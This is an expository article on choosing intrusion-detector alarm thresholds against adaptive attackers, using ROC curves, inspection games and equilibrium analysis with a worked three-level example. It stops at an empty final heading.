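# Setting alarm thresholds against an adaptive attacker: equilibria, best-response dynamics and large action sets

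## Detectors, thresholds and the ideas from game theory they need

An intrusion detector is a program that watches a computer or network and warns its operator when something looks like an attack. A simple one, guarding a server that people log into with a password, counts the login attempts per second from each internet address. A high count is suspicious because an attacker can run a script that tries one password after another faster than any person types (a brute-force attack). The operator chooses an alarm threshold, and the detector raises an alarm whenever the count, or more generally the score it computes, goes above that threshold.

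This is the running example of Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*. In their version, the operator inspects every alarm by hand and blocks the address if the attack is real. With a high threshold, the attacker has a good chance of guessing a password undetected. With a low one, the operator spends a lot of time inspecting alarms set off by users who forgot their passwords. The attacker chooses the attack intensity, which is the number of passwords to try per second. A higher intensity is more profitable but also more visible. Spam filtering and the search for messages hidden in image files have the same structure. Password guessing is still common. According to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*, Microsoft found that more than 97% of attacks on user identities rely on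 brute force or on password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts.

The outcome depends on both the defender's threshold and the attack's intensity, so neither side can choose well without some idea of what the other will do. Game theory studies such problems. The standard method for setting thresholds is older, comes from statistics, and treats the attacker as a fixed source of data.

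### False alarms, missed attacks and the ROC curve

A false alarm is an alarm about harmless activity, and a missed attack is an attack that sets off no alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases above the threshold, and the detection rate is the share of attacks above it. Raising the threshold can only lower both rates, so the operator gets fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

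Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Where The Wild Things Are*, measured the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. They replayed about ten weeks of login records from three sites of CloudLab, a computing facility for academic researchers, through a simulation of Fail2ban, a common tool that temporarily blocks an address after too many failed logins. With a block after five failures, Fail2ban stopped 66.1% of the attacks and blocked 217 legitimate users' addresses. With a block after a single failure, it stopped 85.2% and blocked 1,051. The three sites had 6,189 legitimate addresses, so the false-alarm rate rose from about 3.5% to about 17%. In four years of earlier CloudLab records, every legitimate username had at least one failed login, so any threshold on failures risked blocking legitimate users.

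The ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection theory) plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It starts at the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the detector never raises an alarm, and ends at the top right, where everything raises one. The curve for a detector that guesses at random is the diagonal between these corners, while the curve for a good detector bends far up towards the top left. The two Fail2ban settings correspond only loosely to two points on such a curve, (0.035, 0.661) and (0.17, 0.852), because Singh and colleagues counted attack attempts on one axis and addresses on the other.

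The curve shows which combinations of errors are available. To pick one of them the operator has to put a price on each error.

### The best threshold against attackers who do not react

Let $F(t)$ be the false-alarm rate and $D(t)$ the detection rate at threshold $t$. Let $\pi$ be the share of cases that are attacks, $c_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_M$ the cost of a missed attack. The expected cost per case, which Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, write in the same form, is

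$$K(t) = (1-\pi)\,c_F\,F(t) + \pi\,c_M\,\bigl(1-D(t)\bigr).$$

The first term is the bill for false alarms and the second the bill for missed attacks. At the cheapest threshold a small change in $t$ makes no difference to the total, so the derivative is zero:

$$(1-\pi)\,c_F\,F'(t) = \pi\,c_M\,D'(t).$$

Rearranged, this is a statement about the slope of the ROC curve:

$$\frac{dD}{dF} = \frac{D'(t)}{F'(t)} = \frac{c_F}{c_M}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

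The left side is the increase in the detection rate per unit increase in the false-alarm rate. The right side is the cost ratio weighted by how common harmless cases and attacks are. If the curve gets steadily flatter from left to right, lowering the threshold reduces the expected cost while the curve's slope is greater than the right side, and raises it once the slope is smaller. In an example from Provost and Fawcett, with five harmless cases to every attack and equal costs, the optimal slope is 5, which means a high threshold. If a missed attack costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the optimal slope drops to 1/5 and the threshold is lower.

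Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, worked through a case with figures from a 1998 test that simulated the network traffic of an Air Force base. One day of traffic held 660,000 sessions, of which 43 were intrusion attempts. They assumed that a missed intrusion is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, so moving to a more sensitive setting is worthwhile if the slope is above (1/500) × (659,957/43), or about 31. Their detector had five settings. Going from the fourth to the fifth raises the false-alarm rate from 0.00010 to 0.00015 and the detection rate from 0.70 to 0.72, a slope of 400. The only further step, treating every session as an intrusion, has a slope of about 0.28, so the fifth setting is best. Over the day it produces about 99 false alarms and misses about 12 of the 43 intrusions, which together are as bad as some 6,100 false alarms.

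### What goes wrong when the attacker adapts

We can also write the slope of the ROC curve as a ratio of densities. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be the probability densities of the scores of harmless cases and of attacks. Moving the threshold a little changes $F$ in proportion to $f_0(t)$ and $D$ in proportion to $f_1(t)$, so the slope at $t$ is $f_1(t)/f_0(t)$. The operator estimates $f_1$ from past attacks, but the attacker controls $f_1$.

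In the login data from *SSHafe* (Mitra, Mandal and colleagues, 2026), ordinary users made one attempt per second and at most two, while brute-force attacks made three to five. An alarm above two attempts per second therefore catches every attack with no false alarms, and the slope rule can't improve on it, however the two kinds of error are weighted. An attacker who knows the threshold guesses at two per second, and the detection rate falls from 100% to zero. The attacker gives up rather little, since two guesses per second is still 172,800 a day, compared with 259,200 at three. In the Air Force case, if all 43 intruders learned to keep their scores below the threshold, the day's losses would be equivalent to about 21,600 false alarms, three and a half times what the operator had planned for.

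The operator can collect new data and apply the rule again. The new data show attacks at two per second, so the rule sets the threshold at one. Some ordinary users now set off alarms, and the attacker slows down to one per second. Each threshold is right for the attacks that came before it. Lisý and colleagues therefore call the slope rule optimal only when no rational attacker is trying to avoid detection. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) explain in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* that the usual methods need data drawn independently from one distribution, whereas here an adversary produces part of the data to fool the classifier.

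Mitra and colleagues say that real attackers slow down, or spread their attempts over many addresses, to stay just below the threshold. Abdollahi, Asadi and Ricci (2026), in *NOD*, list such campaigns among the things that current defences handle badly. Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, give better evidence from eight years of login records at a large American research laboratory. Legitimate users there rarely failed more than ten times before they got in, so Javed and Paxson took 20 failures on one server within an hour as a cautious threshold for a single address. They found dozens of attacks that such a threshold misses. In a separate set of records, from two decoy servers in Norway, one campaign in 2010 used 5,568 addresses over 56 days and made about four attempts from each. The records don't show whether the attackers kept these counts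 low to avoid detection, but a per-address threshold would miss them whatever the motive.

Mitra and colleagues' own detector shows how easy it is to go back to choosing a threshold on fixed data. The detector computes a score between 0 and 1 from several features of the login log. They set the threshold at 0.7 because that value did best on their labelled data. They regard the few missed attempts as harmless, since a brute-force attack makes many attempts in quick succession and the detector can catch the next one. That is true of a fast attacker, but the real server logs they print include a slower one. One address tries the usernames "pi", "admin", "minecraft", "huawei" and five others within about 13 minutes, with gaps of half a minute to four minutes. The scores lie between 0.05 and 0.23, so none of the nine attempts raises an alarm.

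The slope rule is still useful, because many attackers don't adapt. Javed and Paxson had to remove 7,476 conspicuous attackers, who averaged 383 attempts each, from their data before they could study the stealthy ones. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared the classical method with a game-theoretic one that allows for the attacker's reaction. They found that firms usually pay less with the game-theoretic method, because the classical one tends to set the detector too strictly or too loosely. But they also found cases where the two methods lead to nearly the same setting and the classical one costs no more, or even less. The classical method needs only an estimate of how frequent attacks are, while the game-theoretic method requires knowing what attackers gain and lose, which is harder to find out.

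Their journal version, *Configuration of Detection Software* (2004), drew a reply from van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*. Van Binsbergen and Marx argue that ordinary decision analysis, in which one decision-maker weighs uncertain outcomes, can handle an opponent who moves second, provided that the analyst includes the opponent's reply in the calculation. This seems right, and it means that the error lies in holding $f_1$ fixed while varying $t$, rather than in minimising expected cost.

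### The vocabulary of games

A *player* is someone who makes a choice that affects the outcome in order to pursue a goal. In the login case, the players are the defender, who sets the threshold, and the attacker, who sets the guessing rate. Users who mistype their passwords also affect the outcome, but they don't react to the threshold, so their mistakes count as chance events.

A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player, and each player has a payoff for every combination of choices. The attacker's payoff rises with the number of guesses that get through and falls if the defender blocks the address. The defender's payoff falls with every false alarm and every missed attack.

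A *pure strategy* is a single choice, such as "raise an alarm above two attempts per second" or "guess twice per second". A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over such choices. For example, the defender might set the threshold at one on a random third of days and at two on the rest, so that the attacker may know the proportions but not today's setting. Randomising can leave the defender better off if the attacker reacts to the defender's strategy. As van Binsbergen and Marx note, it has no benefit against an opponent who never reacts, because the best pure strategy does at least as well as any mixture.

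A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against what the opponent is doing. If the alarm sounds above two attempts per second, the attacker's best response is to make exactly two attempts per second, as long as a short burst of faster guessing isn't worth being blocked. The defender's best response to that attacker is to lower the threshold to one, unless the extra false alarms would do more harm than the attack.

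A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. A threshold of two and a guessing rate of two are not an equilibrium if the defender would do better by lowering the threshold to one. The defender can still lose a lot at an equilibrium, as long as no other strategy would do better against the attacker's current one.

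In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. The login case is almost zero-sum, but an hour the defender wastes on a forgotten password brings the attacker nothing. For this reason, Dritsoula and colleagues criticize zero-sum models of detection as too pessimistic about what the attacker wants.

In the *commitment solution*, or Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender fixes a strategy first. The attacker sees that strategy, though not the outcome of any random draw, and best-responds. The defender therefore picks the strategy that works best given the attacker's response. Lisý and colleagues think this suits publicly known detectors, since an attacker can run a private copy and test each attack against it before sending it. If only pure strategies are allowed, the defender in the login case would compare a threshold of two, where the attacker makes two guesses per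 second, with a threshold of one, where the attacker guesses more slowly but the defender has more forgotten passwords to look into. The defender would then announce the threshold with the smaller total loss.

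## How threshold choice is written down as a game

To model the login case as a game, a modeller has to list what each side can do, assign a number to every outcome, and decide what each side knows when it chooses. Researchers make these choices differently, and a result that holds in one model can fail in another. The results depend heavily on what an attacker loses when caught and on whether the detector can miss an attack by chance. From here on, $s$ stands for the alarm threshold and $t$ for the attack intensity.

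### A threshold against an attack level

In the simplest version each side picks a level. Lisý and colleagues give both players the same set of levels to choose from. The defender picks $s$, the attacker picks $t$, and the detector catches the attack if $t > s$, so an attack exactly at the threshold gets through. The attacker's payoff is

$$u_A(s,t)=\begin{cases} r(t) & \text{if } t\le s\\ -P & \text{if } t>s.\end{cases}$$

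Here $r(t)$ is the reward for an undetected attack, which never falls as the intensity rises, and $P$ is the penalty after detection. In the login case $r(t)$ can be the number of passwords tried per second, and $P$ the loss of a blocked address. An attacker who stays away gets zero. The defender's payoff is

$$u_D(s,t)=\begin{cases} -B(s)-A\,c_M(t) & \text{if } t\le s\\ -B(s) & \text{if } t>s.\end{cases}$$

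$B(s)$ is the background cost, which is the cost the classical method counts from false alarms and from missed attacks by people who never adapt. $c_M(t)$ is the cost of missing an attack of intensity $t$, and $A$ is the number of adaptive attackers per non-adaptive attacker. If $A$ is zero, only $B(s)$ is left, and the defender minimises expected cost as in the classical method.

The ROC curve enters this game only through $B(s)$. The detector always catches an adaptive attacker's attack above the threshold and never catches one at or below it. This assumption seems crude for a detector that confuses users with attackers, but Lisý and colleagues defend it by citing studies in several fields in which attackers who knew a fixed detector could build attacks that stayed just below its threshold. Each threshold then labels one detector in a possibly large family, and intensity $t$ means the strongest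 attack that detector $t$ misses.

The levels can vary continuously, but Lisý and colleagues replace them with a finite grid to compute a solution. They prove that, for a defender who announces a strategy, using the grid raises the defender's cost by at most twice the largest change in cost between neighbouring grid points. With costs on a scale from 0 to 1, 40 thresholds are enough to keep the changes in the cost of adaptive attacks below 2.5%, and at most 80 more do the same for the background cost if it is convex.

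Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2012), in *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game*, had already described a similar game in whole numbers. A spy attacks a file server repeatedly during a fixed period, and the defender classifies the intruder as a spy if the number of hits reaches a threshold. The intruder may instead be a spammer, who mainly attacks the mail server and hits the file server only at random, and classifying a spammer as a spy is a false alarm. The spy wants to stay one hit below the threshold, while the defender wants to set the threshold at exactly the spy's number of hits. An important difference from the payoffs of Lisý and colleagues is that the spy profits from every hit even if the defender identifies the spy afterwards.

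### What detection takes from the attacker

In their later and more general model, Dritsoula and colleagues let the attacker choose a whole list of features $v$, such as the numbers of followers and posts of a fraudulent Twitter account. The defender chooses a classifier $g$, which can be any rule that marks some of the possible lists as attacks. With only 20 possible lists there are already more than a million such rules, though Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by using only thresholds on the attacker's reward. The payoffs are

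$$u_A(v,g)=R(v)-c_d\,\mathbf{1}[g(v)=1],$$

$$u_D(v,g)=-u_A(v,g)-\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,c_F\,F(g).$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[g(v)=1]$ is 1 if the classifier marks $v$ as an attack and 0 otherwise. $R(v)$ is the attacker's reward, which the attacker keeps even if detected. A detected attacker loses $c_d$, and the defender gains the same amount. $\pi$ is the probability that the defender is facing an attacker, $c_F$ is the defender's loss from a false alarm, and $F(g)$ is the share of harmless users whom the classifier marks as attackers.

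Only the false-alarm term keeps this game from being zero-sum, and the attacker can't influence it. If we add that term to the attacker's payoff, the two payoffs sum to zero, and the attacker still ranks attacks against a given classifier in the same order. The original game therefore has the same best responses as this zero-sum game, which is much easier to solve. The damage to the defender can also differ from $R(v)$. The difference depends only on $v$, which the defender doesn't control, so it doesn't affect which classifier is best.

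Dritsoula and colleagues discuss where these assumptions hold. Their model fits malicious apps. By the time an app store removes such an app, its owner has already made money from advertisements and purchases, or collected users' personal data. Removal costs the owner future income, and the store can show the same advertisements in honest apps, so it is reasonable to treat the owner's loss as the store's gain. Dritsoula and colleagues argue similarly for publishers of fake news, who get their readers and advertising money first and lose credibility later. Tax fraud fits only in part. A fine moves money from the fraudster to the tax authority, so loss and gain match, but the fine usually depends on the amount misreported, while $c_d$ has to be the same for every attack. The model doesn't fit spam, because users never see a message that the filter has caught, so the spammer gets nothing for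 it.

Spam and tax fraud pose the same problem because a detected attacker loses more when the attack is bigger. A spammer loses the reward itself, and a tax fraudster pays a larger fine. The same is true in the game of Lisý and colleagues, where a detected attacker loses $r(t)+P$. Password guessing lies between spam and malicious apps. If the operator blocks an address after an hour, the attacker keeps any password found in that hour but gets nothing from later guesses. Which model fits better depends on how fast the operator works through the alarms.

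### Inspection games

The oldest models of this kind come from arms control and have no detector. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, asked how an inspector should use a fixed number of inspections to police a treaty, for example by choosing which seismic events to examine under a ban on nuclear tests. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe the same game with a customs inspector and a smuggler. The game lasts $n$ days, and the inspector can inspect on $k$ of them. The smuggler can act on at most one day, knows $k$, and learns of each inspection as it happens. The inspector gets 1 for catching the smuggler, 0 if the smuggler acts on a day without an inspection, and an amount $q$ between 0 and 1 if the smuggler never acts.

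Suppose there are two days, one inspection and $q = 1/2$. If the smuggler waits on the first day and the inspector inspects, the smuggler can smuggle safely on the second day and the inspector gets 0. If the smuggler waits and the inspector doesn't inspect, an inspection on the second day is certain, so the smuggler gives up and the inspector gets 1/2. Let $x$ be the probability that the inspector inspects on the first day. The inspector gets $x$ on average against a smuggler who acts on the first day and $(1-x)/2$ against one who waits. These are equal at $x = 1/3$, so an inspector who inspects on the first day with probability 1/3 averages at least 1/3 against any smuggler.

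*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) dropped the assumption that one side's gain is the other's loss, and let the inspector announce the random schedule in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) allowed several violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material, the last of which completes a bomb. An inspection in the same period as a violation catches the violator with certainty and ends the game. The violator then incurs a penalty proportional to the reward that violation would have brought, but keeps the rewards of earlier ones. A password guesser who loses an address but keeps the passwords already found is in a similar position.

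In von Stengel's game, the inspector doesn't learn about violations in periods without an inspection. This makes no difference to the inspector's best probabilities, which depend only on the penalty and on how many periods and inspections are left. The missing information therefore doesn't make the game hard to solve, as it usually would. With two inspections for ten periods and a penalty equal to the reward, von Stengel's formula gives a probability of 10/56, or about 18%, for inspecting in the first period, whether the other side plans one violation or five.

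Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applied this kind of model to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. Each passenger either pays the fare or doesn't, and the inspector either checks the passenger or doesn't. Passengers are indifferent between paying and not paying when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. Inspectors are indifferent between checking and not checking when the share of fare dodgers equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. Both conditions hold at equilibrium, so the fines just cover the cost of the checks. Avenhaus says the Munich figures roughly agreed with the first condition, but according to a 1997 newspaper report the fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. One explanation he gives is that habitual fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors in time. The checks are then less random than the model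 requires, which is a problem for any defender who relies on unpredictability.

### Alarms from noisy evidence

In these games the inspector chooses when to inspect, and an inspection shows for certain whether a violation has occurred. An inspector who gets only a noisy measurement again has to choose an alarm threshold. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) therefore presents the general inspection problem as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing.

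Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, worked this out for plants that handle nuclear material. At the end of an accounting period the inspector compares the amount that should be there with the amount measured. Because of measurement errors, the difference follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Its mean is zero if the plant's operator is honest, and $\mu$ if the operator has diverted an amount $\mu$. The inspector raises an alarm if the difference is above $s$. If $\alpha$ is the false-alarm probability at that threshold, the probability of detecting the diversion is

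$$1-\beta=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}-\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a diversion of two standard deviations, a false-alarm probability of 5% gives a detection probability of 64%, and one of 10% gives 76%.

An undetected diversion gives the operator a payoff of 1 and the inspector −1. If the diversion is detected, the operator loses $b$, and the inspector also loses something because it would rather have deterred the diversion. A false alarm hurts both sides. In the models of Lisý and colleagues and of Dritsoula and colleagues, false alarms don't affect the attacker because they fall on other people. In this game they fall on the same operator who is deciding whether to cheat, so a very low threshold makes honesty less attractive.

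The operator can also spread a diversion over several accounting periods. Avenhaus and Zamir split this problem into two games. In the first, $\alpha$ is fixed. The inspector chooses a statistical test to maximize the detection probability, and the operator chooses how to spread the diversion to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum. If errors are normally distributed, the inspector's optimal test is a threshold on the total missing over all periods, and the operator gains nothing by spreading the diversion. The second game is nonzero-sum and determines whether the operator diverts and how large $\alpha$ is. In a treaty example, Avenhaus later made $\alpha$ the inspector's strategy and had the inspector announce it.

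Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, give the attacker more freedom over the noise. The defender sees $n$ observations, each of them one of a finite number of symbols. A harmless user produces them independently from a known distribution $p$. An attacker picks a different distribution $q$ from a set of available ones, at a cost $c(q)$, and produces the observations independently from that. The defender's strategy $\varphi$ is a rule that assigns a probability of an alarm to every possible sequence. With $M(q,\varphi)$ for the probability of missing the attack and $F(\varphi)$ for the false-alarm rate, the payoffs are

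$$u_A=M(q,\varphi)-c(q),\qquad u_D=-M(q,\varphi)-\gamma F(\varphi).$$

The weight $\gamma$ reflects how rare attacks are and how much false alarms matter. Yasodharan and Loiseau also analyse a version for a defender who can't estimate how common attacks are. This defender minimises missed attacks while keeping the false-alarm rate under a fixed limit. Attack intensity appears only indirectly, through $c(q)$. This term is smallest at $q^*$, the distribution the attacker would use if nobody were watching, and any disguise increases it.

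In one numerical example, each observation is 0 or 1. Harmless users produce a 1 with probability 0.5, and the attacker's easiest option is to produce a 1 with probability 0.8. With many observations, the best rule against that option is to raise an alarm if more than about 66% of them are ones. This is again an alarm threshold on a count, but chance can now push a harmless user above it or keep an attacker below it.

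As $n$ grows, the weighted sum of the two error probabilities shrinks exponentially. Yasodharan and Loiseau prove that the rate is the same as if the attacker always used $q^*$, provided that none of the attacker's options is closer to harmless behaviour than to $q^*$, by a measure they define. They also show that the error can shrink more slowly when this condition fails. In a second example, $q^*$ produces a 1 with probability 0.9, but the attacker can lower that probability to 0.6. The error then shrinks at a rate of about 0.032 per observation instead of 0.111, so 100 observations reduce it by a factor of only about 25 instead of about 66,000.

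Yasodharan and Loiseau's game isn't zero-sum, but the rearrangement that worked for malicious apps also works here, because the attacker's cost doesn't depend on $\varphi$ and the false alarms don't depend on $q$. Their statement that they can't rely on the convenient properties of zero-sum games therefore seems too pessimistic, and they use an equivalent zero-sum game themselves when they compute equilibria numerically.

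### Deciding which alarms to investigate

A firm might not investigate every alarm. *Configuration of Detection Software*, by Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, makes the decision to investigate part of the game. In van Binsbergen and Marx's description of the model, the firm chooses a point on the ROC curve, the probability of investigating a user after an alarm, and the probability of investigating a user without one. The user chooses only whether to commit fraud.

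Suppose that fraud is worth 1 to the user and that the penalty after detection is 2. If the firm investigates every alarm and nothing else, a user who commits fraud expects $1-2D$, where $D$ is the detection rate, so fraud is profitable only while $D$ is below one half. A firm that uses the classical method ignores this incentive and sets its threshold from the past share of fraudulent users. If fraud has been rare, the firm may choose a high threshold with a detection rate of 30%, which makes fraud profitable for every user. If fraud has been common, it may choose a detection rate of 90% and accept many false alarms, although a rate just above 50% would have deterred all users. The cases in which Cavusoglu and Raghunathan found the classical method no more expensive arise when the firm and the user choose at the same time.

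In this model a user can't respond to a stricter detector by committing a smaller, less visible fraud, whereas the password guesser can slow down. Lisý and colleagues point out that the model also restricts the firm, which can randomise which cases it investigates but must choose a single point on the ROC curve. *Optimal configuration of intrusion detection systems* (Smirnova and Mishra, 2021) continues this work with an algorithm that finds a setting from the detector's ROC curve, the firm's costs and the hackers' reactions.

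### Comparing the assumptions

| Model | Attacker chooses | Defender chooses | Attacker's loss from detection | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisý and colleagues | intensity, or no attack | threshold | the reward and a fixed penalty | certain above the threshold |
| Dritsoula and colleagues | list of features | any classifier | a fixed cost only | certain if the classifier marks the list |
| Yasodharan and Loiseau | distribution of the data | alarm rule for $n$ observations | the benefit of passing as harmless | uncertain |
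| Von Stengel | when to violate | when to inspect | that violation's reward and a proportional penalty | certain during an inspection |
| Avenhaus and Zamir | whether and how to divert | test and false-alarm probability | the gain and a fixed penalty | uncertain |

The usual analysis of these games assumes that both sides know all the payoffs. Dritsoula and colleagues explicitly assume this, and also that both sides know how harmless users behave. To find a best response, however, an attacker needs to learn only the chance of detection for each possible attack, which repeated testing can reveal. It doesn't need to know the defender's penalty for false alarms. The defender still has to estimate the attacker's rewards and penalties.

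These games also usually include only one type of strategic attacker. Lisý and colleagues treat many attackers as a single player because they all have the same rewards and penalties. Dritsoula and colleagues warn that two or more types of strategic attacker would change their game significantly, and that they could no longer write it as a single payoff table. This is a limitation because a server on the open internet faces both careless and patient attackers.

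The models also differ in timing. Dritsoula and colleagues, like Yasodharan and Loiseau, have each side choose without seeing the other's choice. Maschler lets the inspector announce a strategy first. Lisý and colleagues analyse both versions.

### The three-level game

Readers can check claims about thresholds by hand if the game is small enough. The game below and its numbers are invented for illustration. The game has the form that Lisý and colleagues use, except that every attacker adapts.

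The defender chooses a threshold of 1, 2 or 3, and the attacker chooses an intensity of 1, 2 or 3. The defender loses 7 from false alarms at threshold 1, 2 at threshold 2 and nothing at threshold 3. An attack of intensity $t$ goes undetected if $t$ is at most the threshold. The attacker then gains $t$, and the defender loses a further $4t$. If $t$ is above the threshold, the detector catches the attack, the attacker loses 2, and the defender loses only the amount from false alarms.

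The defender's costs, which the defender wants to keep low, are:

| | Intensity 1 | Intensity 2 | Intensity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold 1** | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| **Threshold 2** | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| **Threshold 3** | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The attacker's payoffs, which the attacker wants to make high, are:

| | Intensity 1 | Intensity 2 | Intensity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold 1** | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| **Threshold 2** | 1 | 2 | −2 |
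| **Threshold 3** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At threshold 2 and intensity 2, for example, the defender loses 2 to false alarms and 8 to the attack, a total of 10, and the attacker earns 2. An attack of intensity 1 gets through at every threshold and earns the attacker 1. Adding an option to stay away for a payoff of zero would therefore change nothing, so the tables leave it out.

The game isn't zero-sum, and the rearrangement for malicious apps doesn't make it so. Catching an attack of intensity 2 makes the attacker worse off by 4 and the defender better off by 8. At intensity 3, the attacker loses 5 and the defender gains 12. The defender's gain is 2 times the attacker's loss in the first case and 2.4 times in the second, so no change of units makes the losses and gains match in both.

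The defender's best response to an intensity is the threshold with the lowest cost in that intensity's column of the first table. The attacker's best response to a threshold is the intensity with the highest payoff in that threshold's row of the second table. For example, the attacker's best response to threshold 2 is intensity 2, and the defender's best response to intensity 2 is threshold 1.

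## When a fixed threshold can be part of an equilibrium

In the three-level game, threshold 2 and intensity 2 are not an equilibrium, because the defender would rather switch to threshold 1. An equilibrium in which each side makes one definite choice is a pure equilibrium. If a game has none, an operator with a fixed threshold will always find that another one would have been better once the attacker has adapted. The three-level game has nine pairs of choices to check:

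| Threshold, intensity | Defender's best switch (cost) | Attacker's best switch (payoff) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | to threshold 3 (11 to 4) | none |
| 1, 2 | none | to intensity 1 (−2 to 1) |
| 1, 3 | to threshold 2 (7 to 2) | to intensity 1 (−2 to 1) |
| 2, 1 | to threshold 3 (6 to 4) | to intensity 2 (1 to 2) |
| 2, 2 | to threshold 1 (10 to 7) | none |
| 2, 3 | none | to intensity 2 (−2 to 2) |
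| 3, 1 | none | to intensity 3 (1 to 3) |
| 3, 2 | to threshold 1 (8 to 7) | to intensity 3 (2 to 3) |
| 3, 3 | to threshold 2 (12 to 2) | none |

No pair has "none" in both columns, so there is no pure equilibrium. The attacker gains by switching unless the intensity equals the threshold, and at all three pairs where they are equal, the defender would do better with a different threshold.

### Why certain detection usually rules it out

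The same argument works for any game with the payoffs of Lisý and colleagues, provided the reward rises strictly with intensity and detection carries a penalty. Suppose threshold $s$ and intensity $t$ form a pure equilibrium. If $t>s$, the detector catches the attack, and the attacker would do better by lowering the intensity to $s$. If $t<s$, the attacker could earn more by attacking at $s$, which would also go undetected. So $t=s$. Staying away is no better, because an attack at the threshold earns at least zero.

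The defender now pays $B(s)+A\,c_M(s)$, the background cost plus the damage from the adaptive attack. At any lower threshold $s'$ the detector would catch the attack, and the defender would pay only $B(s')$. At a higher one the attack would still get through. The defender therefore stays at $s$ only if

$$B(s')\ \ge\ B(s)+A\,c_M(s)\quad\text{for every } s'<s,$$

$$B(s')\ \ge\ B(s)\quad\text{for every } s'>s.$$

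Together these conditions mean that $s$ has the lowest background cost, so the classical method picks it. They also require every lower threshold to have a background cost that exceeds that of $s$ by at least the damage the attack does. In the three-level game, the classical method picks threshold 3, which has no false alarms. Threshold 3 would be part of an equilibrium if the false-alarm costs at thresholds 1 and 2 were each at least 12, but they are 7 and 2.

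If the background cost is continuous, a slightly lower threshold costs only slightly more, so the first condition fails wherever a missed attack does real damage. An example that Lisý and colleagues use for another purpose shows the size of the effect. The background cost of a threshold $s$ is $1-s$ up to 1/2 and $s$ from there on, and adaptive attacks that get through add a cost of 2. The classical threshold is 1/2, and once the attacker matches it, the defender's total cost is 2.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.49 reduces the total to 0.51.

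This leaves two exceptions. The lowest threshold has nothing below it, so it is part of a pure equilibrium if it also has the lowest background cost, as it does when false alarms cost nothing. The other exception arises when the background cost jumps as the threshold is lowered. In Mitra and colleagues' login data, a threshold of two attempts per second sets off no false alarms, but any lower threshold, even 1.99, raises an alarm on every user who makes two attempts. If those alarms cost more than an attacker who guesses twice per second, a threshold of two and a guessing rate of two are a pure equilibrium, and the operator tolerates the slow attack. Such jumps are plausible for scores that count things, because harmless behaviour is concentrated on a few whole numbers.

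A third possibility arises only if detected attackers keep their reward, as in the model of Dritsoula and colleagues. They remark that most interesting instances of their game have no pure equilibrium, since the opponent of a predictable player can either evade detection completely or be sure of catching the attack. A pure equilibrium can exist, however, when one attack is so profitable that the attacker chooses it even if detection is certain. Suppose the most profitable malicious app earns its owner 10 before the store removes it, the next best earns 6, and removal costs the owner 3. The owner chooses the first app even if the store is certain to remove it, since 10 − 3 is more than 6. If removing such apps is worth the false alarms, a fixed threshold just below 10 is then part of an equilibrium in which the store detects the app but does not deter its owner.

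### Equilibria that a coarse grid creates

Lisý and colleagues compute their solutions on a finite grid, which always has jumps and can therefore have a pure equilibrium that the underlying game lacks. Take the same example, but with adaptive attackers so rare that the attacks that get through add only 0.2 to the defender's cost. On a grid of three thresholds, 0, 1/2 and 1, the background costs are 1, 0.5 and 1. If both sides choose 1/2, the defender's total cost is 0.7. Switching to 0 would raise it to 1, and switching to 1 would raise it to 1.2. The attacker can't gain by switching either, so the pair is a pure equilibrium. If the grid also contains 0.4, the defender can switch to it and catch the attack at a total cost of 0.6, so the pair is no longer an equilibrium.

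A pure equilibrium is suspicious when the grid's steps are small. If neighbouring thresholds differ by at most $\Delta$ in background cost, the first condition can hold above the lowest threshold only where the attack does at most $\Delta$ in damage. On the finer grids that Lisý and colleagues suggest, $\Delta$ is 2.5% of the cost scale. A pure equilibrium on such a grid would mean that the adaptive attacks hardly matter, or that the detector's real ROC curve has a jump at that point.

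Lisý and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium on the grid is an approximate equilibrium of the continuous game. The attacker can't gain by choosing an intensity between two grid points, because the next grid point up carries the same risk of detection and at least the same reward. The defender can gain at most $2\Delta$ by choosing a threshold between grid points, where $\Delta$ now also covers the steps in the loss from missed attacks. The three-point equilibrium above is approximate in this sense, since the defender can reduce its loss by almost 0.2 by setting the threshold just under 1/2. Whether 0.2 is small depends on the size of the other payoffs, and here it equals the whole damage from the attack.

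### What the general theorem requires

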